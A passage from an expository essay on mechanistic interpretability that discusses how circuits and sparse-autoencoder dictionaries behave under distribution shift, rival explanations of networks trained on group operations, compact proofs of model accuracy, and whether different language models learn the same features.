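One task was entity binding, with prompts like "The coin is in box A, the ring is in box B. Box A contains the". In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

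The overall count may make the problem look somewhat more general than it is. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, while all nine pairs for completing repeated sequences transferred in both directions. Rai and colleagues also count any shortfall larger than the estimated noise as a failure, so some failures may be small. But the drop from 0.93 to 0.27 is large, and the questions differ only in which object they ask about.

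### Dictionaries under distribution shift

SAEs have the same problem, because they learn their dictionaries from a particular set of activations. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when the text changes, for example from one language to another. New text can rotate the active subspace, the few directions that carry most of the squared length of the activations, away from the directions the dictionary covers. Lim and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at least proportional to the square of the distance between the two subspaces.

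For example, suppose that activations have two dimensions, and that on new text the mean squared activation is 9 along one direction and 1 along the direction at right angles to it. The best dictionary with room for one direction uses the first, which leaves an error of 1. If the direction learned from the old text is 30 degrees off from this one, the error is 3.

Lim and colleagues' remedy is to rotate the dictionary to fit unlabelled activations from the new text, then refit its entries. The encoder stays the same, so each input still activates the same latents to the same degree. They report that this matches or beats full retraining on the new text in tests of causal effects. But the latents now stand for different directions, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a latent's activity the same doesn't guarantee that its meaning or effects are unchanged. If every kind of text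 needs its own dictionary, the full explanation is longer than any single dictionary.

The choice of training text can also affect how repeatable a dictionary is. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on text unlike the model's training data learn latents that vary more with the random starting point than those of SAEs trained on text the model generated. The difference was clear for instruction datasets but less pronounced for ordinary web text.

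A causal intervention that works as expected on familiar inputs may also fail on new ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a latent found in texts where gender and profession are correlated. Changing that latent might have the expected effect in those texts but not in texts without the correlation, where the model may use the latent differently or rely on other latents.

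### Which inputs to count

For Kitcher, an explanation unifies more if it yields more conclusions from the same patterns. In the bracket example, the explanation without a₂ gives the right depth for 990 of 1,000 familiar brackets and for 500 of 1,000 new ones. So how much it unifies depends on which thousand brackets we count, even though the network is the same.

We could count kinds of behaviour instead of individual inputs. The explanation then covers three of the four depths in both sets. But researchers have to choose what the kinds are, and the total would change if they treated each type of bracket at each depth as a separate kind. Counting every possible input once would avoid these choices, but almost all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, so an explanation chosen this way would mostly describe how a language model responds to gibberish.

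A better option is to make the inputs part of the claim. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. "The network reads depth from a₁ for brackets up to depth 3" is true, and it remains true whatever the network does with deeper brackets. It is also narrower than "the network reads depth from a₁", so a unificationist should give it less credit. Researchers overstate their results when they test only the narrow claim but report the broad one.

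### Can new data repair the standard?

Researchers can test an explanation on data they didn't use to build it. If the data come from the same source, this test detects explanations that memorise their examples. It would miss the error in the bracket copy, because the copy would agree with the network on about 99% of any new sample with the same mix of depths.

Shifted data are a stronger test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count both kinds of data towards an explanation's fruitfulness, but compare shifted data to observations that a scientist seeks out to refute a theory. As with alignment maps, someone has to choose the right shift. A team that tried longer strings and new types of bracket, but not greater depths, would learn nothing about a₂. Success on several shifts is still good evidence that an explanation will predict the network's behaviour on similar ones.

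A simplified copy's accuracy on new inputs is much weaker evidence about the network's mechanism than about its input-output behavior. In the three-unit network, "square x and take the square root" describes the wrong steps but gives the right output for every possible input, so no new data could reveal the error.

Rai and colleagues found a less artificial example by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. They also found a single circuit using an equal mixture of the two tasks. On held-out examples, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. This circuit seems to be largely two circuits put together, with some shared parts, although its scores make it look like one mechanism that unifies two abilities.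 Of its connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 28% in both.

Broadening the data made this circuit work on more inputs but hid the differences between those inputs. Rai and colleagues propose first grouping the examples by which connections matter for each, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right, since differences within a single mechanism could also put examples into different groups.

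A failure on shifted data is also hard to interpret. If a circuit stops working, the network may have switched to another mechanism, or it may be using the same mechanism as before and the circuit left out part of it. When a circuit transfers in only one direction, Rai and colleagues say, one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may be distinct but overlap. Measuring how many connections the circuits share doesn't settle which is true. The median overlap between circuits was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither.

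Ablations on the new inputs can help distinguish these possibilities. In the bracket network, setting a₂ to zero at depth 4 lowers the reading from 4 to 3, the same mistake the copy makes. Setting a₂ to zero at depth 2 changes nothing, while ablating a₁ makes the reading wrong at both depths. The network therefore uses a₁ throughout and adds a₂ for deeper brackets, so the copy failed because it lacked a₂. If ablating a₁ had made no difference at depth 4, that would have suggested that the network uses a different mechanism for deep brackets.

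## One explanation for two rivals: networks trained on group operations

Researchers can disagree about how a network works even when they can inspect every weight and test every possible input. This happened with small networks trained to combine members of a mathematical group. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two members into a member of the set. One member, the identity, leaves any member it is combined with unchanged, and every member has an inverse that undoes it.

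The six ways to rearrange three objects form a group called S₃. Suppose y swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and x swaps those in places 2 and 3. Doing y and then x, written x ⋆ y, sends the object in place 1 to place 2 and then to place 3. Doing x first would send it to place 2, so the order matters.

The network receives x and y and gives every member z of the group a score. Its answer is the z with the highest score, which should be x ⋆ y. It has one hidden layer of neurons and computes

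score(z) = w(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)]

Neuron i adds a number for x to a number for y, and uᵢ(z) is its output weight for z. Most experiments used S₅, the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, which gives 14,400 possible input pairs.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with representation theory. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined member. For S₃, we can put the three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every rearrangement then rotates the triangle, reflects it or leaves it alone, and a 2-by-2 matrix can describe this. If ρ(x) is the matrix for x, the proposed algorithm has three steps:

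1. Look up ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(x ⋆ y).
3. Score each z by the trace of ρ(x ⋆ y)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is the inverse of z and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

If z is the right answer, the final product is the identity matrix, which has a trace of 2. For a wrong answer it is a rotation, with a trace of −1, or a reflection, with a trace of 0.

In the most closely studied S₅ network, two representations accounted for nearly all the variance of the input weights and 85% of the variance of the scores. For the larger representation, the part of the neurons' activity that matched ρ(x ⋆ y) made up only 11% of the variance, but ablating that part raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

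Chughtai and colleagues found the same algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, but networks that differed only in their random starting points often used different representations. They call this weak universality. Under strong universality, all the networks would have learned the same features.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and found no evidence that it multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They explained the network using cosets instead. The rearrangements that leave 1 in place form a subgroup, a smaller group within the full group. Combining every member of the subgroup with the same rearrangement gives a coset, such as all the rearrangements that send 1 to 3.

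One neuron can test whether x ⋆ y belongs to this coset. Suppose y sends 1 to k, and x sends j to 3. Then x ⋆ y sends 1 to 3 exactly when j = k. If l(x) = j and r(y) = −k, the neuron's input is zero whenever the answer is in the coset. If the neuron fires, the answer doesn't send 1 to 3, so the network can raise the scores of rearrangements that send 1 elsewhere. The neuron also doesn't fire when j is smaller than k, so the network needs other neurons for those cases. Neurons for other pairs of places narrow the answer down to one rearrangement.

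Stander and colleagues found that over 99% of the neurons in their networks varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within them at all. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 S₅ networks. Several other interventions on the networks also gave the results they had predicted.

The scores provide little evidence for choosing between the two explanations. For S₃, the trace in step 3 is one less than the number of objects that z and the right answer send to the same place. A network that counted shared cosets could therefore produce the same ranking as one that multiplied matrices. Stander and colleagues argue that this is why the scores correlate with traces.

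### How the neurons fit together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed a third explanation. It uses what they call a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ only shuffle among themselves. The three corners of the triangle are a ρ-set, because every rotation or reflection in S₃ moves corners to corners. In the proposed circuit there is a neuron for each ordered pair of vectors b and b′ in the set, with

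l(x) = bᵀρ(x)a, r(y) = −aᵀρ(y)b′, u(z) = −bᵀρ(z)b′

where a is a vector that all the neurons in the circuit share.

For S₃ this gives nine neurons, each of which tests whether the answer sends some place s to some place t. The neuron described above has s = 1 and t = 3. The vector a determines which numbers stand for the three places. We can again use 1, 2 and 3, since adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. Each neuron's output weight is −1 for answers that send s to t and ½ for all others.

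For every x and y, three of the nine neurons fire, with activations of 1, 1 and 2. The right answer makes none of the moves that these three neurons test, so it scores ½ × 4 = 2. Every wrong answer makes at least one of these moves, which lowers its score.

| Answer | Trace | Moves in common with the right answer | ρ-set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| The three answers one swap away | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ and −1 |
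| The other two answers | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The right answer leads by 1½ points for every x and y, so checking one pair of inputs is enough to check all 36. More generally, the scores in such a circuit depend only on x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹, a property Wu and colleagues call bi-equivariance.

Wu and colleagues' account combines an observation from each rival. Each neuron uses a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. Its input numbers are also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found, because l(x) depends only on which place x sends to t. Wu and colleagues prove that a function on the group has both properties exactly when it has the form of l(x) above, for some ρ-set whose vectors each stay fixed under part of the group.

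They argue that both earlier accounts were incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication in step 2. Stander and colleagues described when a neuron's input should be zero, but many choices of numbers would meet that condition. For example, if 2 and 2.01 stood for two of the places, the neuron would barely fire for some answers outside the coset. The coset account also doesn't explain why each neuron uses only one representation.

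The new account also explains an earlier puzzle. Chughtai and colleagues found that S₅ networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, although they had expected the two to be about equally complex. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest suitable ρ-set has 5 vectors for the more common representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

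### Causal tests that a false explanation passes

Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks trained on addition modulo 53. This group has no subgroups except itself and the identity, so these networks can't use the coset algorithm. The table gives the accuracy after each intervention.

| Intervention | S₅ | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the numbers for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
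| Reverse the sign of the numbers for x only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The pattern is the same in both columns. Stander and colleagues found it especially telling that replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, but the loss fell for addition too. Wu and colleagues explain this by writing ReLU(s) as (s + |s|)/2. In the ρ-set circuit, the s terms cancel when the network sums over its neurons, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value roughly doubles all the scores, which makes the network more confident in its right answers.

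The interventions could have refuted the coset account, so they were worth doing. But they give it little support against rival accounts that predict the same results.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

For a stricter test, Wu and colleagues used a method from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A program called a verifier takes a network's weights and an explanation of them, and calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false, so a record of the program's run is a proof of the bound. The length of the proof is proportional to the program's running time.

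Testing every input gives the exact accuracy, but the proof is long. A good explanation should give a nearly exact bound with much less work. Wu and colleagues' verifier does this in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Compare the two sets of weights to limit how much smaller the lead could be in the real network.
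4. Count the pairs of inputs for which the lead must still be positive.

If the idealised lead is 5 points and the real lead can be at most 3 points smaller, the real network must be right. If the real lead could be up to 6 points smaller, the verifier can't count that pair as correct, even if the network gets it right.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework treats this as a joint test of accuracy and simplicity. The test resembles a two-part code in that respect, but it measures calculation instead of bits and assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts to the values that do the most damage. A lookup table of outputs is useless because the verifier would still have to check every entry.

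Gross and colleagues first tried the method on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend much more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Testing all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that uses part of the explanation takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Proofs with about 2²¹ operations rely on more of the explanation, including approximations that don't hold exactly for the networks, and the best of them guarantees about 70%.

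### Unified or correct in detail?

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Testing every input took 2.20 seconds on average, compared with 0.75 seconds for the ρ-set verifier. The verifier's advantage should grow with larger groups, because the computation needed to test every input rises with the cube of the group's size, while the verifier's rises only with the square.

The ρ-set bounds were mostly either near 100% or zero, with an average of 50.4%. The verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. The researchers inspected the networks and found that 55 fitted the explanation, with an average bound of 91.7%. In the others, either the vector a differed between neurons or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The explanation did worse on some other groups, failing to fit 78% of networks trained on A₅, the group of 60 even rearrangements of five objects.

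The coset verifier could guarantee no more than 0% accuracy for any network. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions in turning the coset account into a program, so the result doesn't prove the account false. They didn't report a separate verifier for the matrix account, which doesn't cover the step that a verifier would most need to shorten.

All 100 networks had the two properties that the earlier papers identified, but the new verifier could prove nothing about nearly half of them. Its bounds also depended on every neuron sharing the same a and on no pair being missing. This suggests that the new account did better because its details were correct, not because it reconciled the earlier papers.

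However, these details are valuable because they unify the network's behaviour. They imply bi-equivariance, so one calculation on the idealised network covers all 14,400 pairs, much as Kitcher wanted one pattern of argument to yield many conclusions. This calculation counts towards the verifier's result only if the network's actual weights are close enough to the idealised ones.

The running time of a compact proof doesn't include the work of finding the explanation. The bounds cover only accuracy, and Wu and colleagues couldn't get useful bounds on the loss, which depends on how confident the network is. An explanation could therefore do very well on this test and still leave the scores the network gives wrong answers mostly unexplained.

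### The clock and the pizza

Addition modulo n, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, is also a group operation. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found that a network trained on addition modulo 113 places the numbers around several circles and adds their angles. Chughtai and colleagues showed that this method is a special case of their matrix algorithm, since a matrix can represent a rotation.

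*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) called this algorithm the clock and described a second one, the pizza, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. To add 3 and 5 on a 12-hour clock face, the clock algorithm produces the point at 8, while the pizza algorithm produces a point midway between 3 and 5, in the direction of 4. Doubling 4 gives 8, but so does doubling 10, because 20 is 8 on a clock face. The network therefore has to treat opposite directions alike.

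The average of 3 and 5 lies 87% of the way from the centre to the rim, the average of 2 and 6 lies 50% of the way, and the average of 1 and 7 is the centre, which has no direction. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, with the numbers in a different order around each. The training settings influence which algorithm a network learns, and one network can contain both.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) claim that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which, for example, lets us find a sum modulo 12 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. If the remainders are 2 and 0, the sum is in both of the cosets {2, 5, 8, 11} and {0, 4, 8}, so it must be 8.

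This doesn't work directly if n is prime, because there are no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a run of numbers at equal steps around the circle. With n = 67 and steps of 11, one example is {45, 56, 0, 11, 22}. A neuron fires most strongly in the middle of such a run and more weakly towards its ends. A wrong answer may be close to the right one on one circle but is unlikely to be close on all of them.

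They prove that relatively few circles are enough. If the network uses m circles chosen at random, the right answer scores m, and with probability at least q it leads every other answer by more than δm, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2q)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

To give the right answer a lead of a tenth of its score with a probability of one half, a network needs 4 circles when n is 59 and 8 when n is 5,900. In the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained, the number of circles did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. The input to individual neurons also looked much the same in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks once the researchers had ordered the numbers around the circle.

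The common algorithm is therefore informative, since a network that memorised its answers would not be expected to show this pattern. But McCracken and colleagues present it as a template that allows different low-level implementations. They unify the clock and the pizza by omitting the step where they differ, whereas Wu and colleagues unified their two rivals by adding detail. In Kitcher's terms, the template covers more networks because it is less stringent. A causal test could still distinguish the clock from the pizza. Ablating one circle should have little effect in a pizza network for pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on it, but a clock network uses the circle equally for all pairs.

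### Noise in larger networks

The compact proofs by Gross and Wu and their colleagues cover only networks with one layer of attention or one hidden layer, trained on exact mathematical tasks. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) also derived error bounds for networks that do modular addition. It is unclear whether anyone had taken the method much further by 2026.

Gross and colleagues identify noise as the main obstacle. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small, unrelated effects, each of which raises or lowers a score by 0.01. These mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 1. But a verifier without information about how they combine has to allow for a total of 100, so it couldn't confirm a lead of 5 points. In the transformers that pick the largest number, approximating several matrices separately gave a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made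 the bound useless. Errors can compound further with every layer.

There may be no short explanation of why the noise in a network cancels, so an explanation could describe the mechanism correctly and still yield no useful bound. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case, which would no longer be proofs. Proving that a language model is accurate is also difficult because the proof needs an exact definition of the right answer, and most of what people ask these models has no such definition.

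## Do different networks learn the same features?

Unificationists value a feature found in many networks more than one found in a single network, because one pattern then yields more conclusions. Shared features can also save bits. The dictionary of 25,000 latents for GPT-2 Small takes about 134 million bits. If another network of the same width had the same features in rotated coordinates, we could describe its dictionary by giving only the rotation. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, so at 7 bits each it takes about 2 million bits, or 1.5% of what a new dictionary would take.

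The hypothesis that different networks learn the same features or algorithms is called universality. Networks trained on group operations supported only a weak version of it, since they often used different representations in the same algorithm. For language models, people may have any of three claims in mind:

- SAEs trained on the same network from different random starting points, or seeds, find the same latents.
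- Networks of the same design, trained from different seeds, have the same features.
- Networks from different families, with different designs and training data, have the same features.

Researchers often use SAEs to compare networks. If two SAEs trained on the same network learn different features, it is hard to interpret differences between SAEs trained on different networks.

### One network, two dictionaries

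Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and saw the same text in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. An SAE's latents have no natural order, so the researchers matched the latents of the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions, which determine when each latent is active, and once on the decoder directions, which determine what each latent adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

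Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test, but the latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of only about 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a network uses.

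Other studies report very different shares. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93% for an SAE with only 15 latents. In one of the embedding models that Peng and colleagues studied, the share fell from 92% with 512 latents to 55% with 32,768. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) finds matches for only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents. It counts two latents as matched if each is the other's nearest neighbour and their similarity is at least 0.7. This rule is probably not the main reason for the low figure, since Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share when they simply took each latent's nearest neighbour.

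The latents an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on and in what order. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well, but only 2% of its latents closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. According to *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), when two SAEs started from identical weights but saw their data in different orders, only 30% of their latents matched, at a stricter threshold of 0.9.

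### Equally good dictionaries

Two dictionaries can share no latents and still be equally good. Suppose some of a network's activations lie in a plane and point in every direction equally often, as they might if they represented compass directions. Dictionary A has latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and dictionary B has them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Latent values can't be negative, but each dictionary can rebuild any point in the plane by scaling and adding the two latents on either side of it. By symmetry, the two dictionaries are equally accurate and sparse.

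The closest latents in A and B are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. But both dictionaries span the same plane, so they agree perfectly when compared as subspaces.

Now suppose the activations only point at 0, 120 or 240 degrees. Dictionary A needs one active latent for each activation and B needs two, so A is better, but both comparisons give the same results as before.

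| Directions of the activations | Active latents, A | Active latents, B | Latents matched | Subspace shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All directions equally often | 2 | 2 | 0 of 3 | 100% |
| Only 0, 120 and 240 degrees | 1 | 2 | 0 of 3 | 100% |

In the first case, one-to-one matching is too strict because it counts an arbitrary choice of axes as a disagreement. Comparing subspaces is too lenient in the second case, since it can't distinguish a good dictionary from a worse one. Subspace comparison is also uninformative for whole dictionaries, because their thousands of latents normally span the entire activation space.

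*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of arbitrary axes in GPT-2. The team trained 96 SAEs on one layer, each with 16,384 latents, and checked how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the other 95 with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

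The unstable latents were active less often than the stable ones, and their descriptions mentioned fragments of words more often. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many. But the unstable latents of different SAEs lay in much the same region of activation space. That region is large, with roughly 60% as many dimensions as the whole space by the researchers' measure. Even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of a random vector's squared length.

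Their simulation shows the mechanism more clearly. They built 32-dimensional vectors out of 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly from every seed, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real network arises this way.

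More data can't remove this sort of disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same latents under four conditions. One condition is that all the best solutions use the same features. The plane with evenly spread activations violates it, because every rotation of a good dictionary is equally good. In GPT-2, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

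Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that the stable latents in Pythia-70m tend to be more crowded than the unstable ones. (They are not the Lim and colleagues who rotated dictionaries to fit new text.) They had expected isolated latents to be more stable, since a crowded region seemed to leave more freedom in choosing directions. They measured crowding as a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. If we pick one stable and one unstable latent at random, the stable one is more crowded about 82% of the time. Ranking the two by how often they are active gives the right order only 61% of the time.

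Crowding could produce false matches, since another SAE is more likely to have some latent close to a crowded one. Lim and colleagues checked for this by testing whether matched latents were active on the same tokens. Their activity had a typical correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match, and the correlation was highest in the most crowded regions, so the matches seem genuine. One explanation the researchers suggest is that crowded regions may contain concepts so important that every SAE has to represent them in detail.

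### Networks trained from different seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons in five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. Over 100 million tokens, only 1% to 5% of the neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across models, and these usually had clear interpretations. The models may still have many features in common, because a feature can be spread over many neurons.

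The same feature can also point in different directions in two networks. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running total of activations called the residual stream. If we rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, the network computes nearly the same function. We should therefore expect networks trained from different seeds to use different coordinates.

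*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested this on nine Pythia-70m models. In the middle and later layers, an SAE trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations less accurately than predicting their average would. After McCann fitted a single rotation to align the two models' activations, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

This is weaker evidence for shared features than it seems. McCann also studied a tiny network that processes brackets, where an SAE explained 97% to 99% of the variance of another network's rotated activations. But it also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance, so an SAE can do well on a second network even if the two don't have the same features. Individual latents in the Pythia models agreed much less. Even after rotation, a latent's activity in two models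 had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer.

McCann also found, puzzlingly, that latents from SAEs trained on different Pythia models had an average best cosine similarity above 0.9 before any rotation. If the models' coordinates differ by a random rotation, this should be about 0.16, the typical best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions. One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights and didn't move far from them. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all started from the same seed. Apparent matches between its dictionaries for different layers may partly reflect the shared seed.

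### Different sizes and different families

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared how latents are arranged in different models. They paired each latent with the one in the other model whose activity correlated most with its own. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs that reused a latent. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

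Their main measure, SVCCA, finds the linear combinations of coordinates that make the two sets of paired directions correlate most strongly, then averages the correlations. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A second measure, which compares the distances between latents within each model, gave 0.195, but this was also far above chance. The scores can differ because SVCCA allows the space to be stretched as well as rotated.

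The latents that pass the filters are arranged similarly in both models. But the scores cover only a minority of latents, which the researchers selected partly for responding to the same words. The models in each pair also shared a tokenizer, and most pairs came from one family.

Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's activations. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) ran the early layers of one model, applied a linear map plus a constant to its activations, and ran the later layers of another model on the result. The table gives the loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better.

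| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

For GPT-2, running the early layers of the smaller model, converting the activations, and finishing with the later layers of the larger model works almost exactly as well as using the smaller model throughout. This is better evidence of shared features than a similarity score, because the later layers have to compute predictions from the converted activations. The results for the Pythia and Gemma pairs are weaker.

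Chen and colleagues also used the maps to transfer individual directions between models. After transfer, directions that made Gemma respond in a given language worked well for some languages and poorly for others. In GPT-2, they separated structural latents from semantic ones by rewriting sentences to keep the structure but change the subject. A latent for the last comma in a list, for example, is active whether the list contains fruit or pets. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, but semantic latents tended to transfer either well or badly. The larger model may use its extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. All of these comparisons were between models of the same family.

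In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first aligned matching stretches of text. Each latent has a separate direction in each model. In half of the training steps, the four models' combined latent values determine which latents are active. The other half use only one model's values, so that the dictionary also works for a single model. The loss includes the error in reconstructing each model's activations from the other models' latent values.

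The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average when used with one model at a time, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. The activity of its latents correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as that of latents trained separately and then matched. For a unificationist, replacing four lists of latents with one seems well worth the small loss of accuracy, though it mainly reduces the number of labels. Each model still has its own encoder and decoder, so the directions take as many bits as those of four separate dictionaries of the same size.

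The training also rewards agreement. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures may partly reflect the loss, although they did not train the latents to have the same meanings. If several networks had activations spread evenly in a plane, this method would pick corresponding axes for all of them, even though other axes would describe each network equally well. SharedSAE therefore shows that a common dictionary can describe all four models, but not that it describes each model better than other dictionaries would.

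### From agreement to reality

Many people would take agreement between networks as evidence that a feature is real. The argument is roughly:

1. The same feature appears in many separately trained networks.
2. This would be an unlikely coincidence if the feature were an accident of one training run.
3. The feature is therefore real, in the sense that the networks represent and use it.

The second premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The agreement, like the match between Myrvold's two lists of coin flips, suggests a common origin but doesn't identify it. Language models share several things that could produce the same latents.

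Networks may share features because they share training data. Models trained on similar web text might all have a feature for Supreme Court citations because the text contains many of them. The feature could still be real in each model, but the agreement would give us no reason to expect it in a model trained on something else. An SAE latent might also reflect patterns in the text that a network passes along without having learned anything about them, as with SAEs trained on networks with random weights.

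Networks may also learn the same features because they share an architecture. Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons that switch off attention heads, and such neurons would be useless in a network without attention heads.

Agreement can also come from the method used to find features. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, normally gives the same directions every time we run it on the same activations, but this doesn't make them features. The choice of SAE also has a large effect on agreement, even when the network is the same. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones. The figures of 52% and 10% given earlier were for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest latent values. Both kinds had just over 60 active latents per token, but the more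 stable kind explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an even larger effect. TopK SAEs for GPT-2 with different seeds shared only 6% of their 50 top-ranked latents. A "bypass" design, meant to deal with the network's few enormous activations, raised this to 79% but hardly changed the overlap across the whole dictionary.

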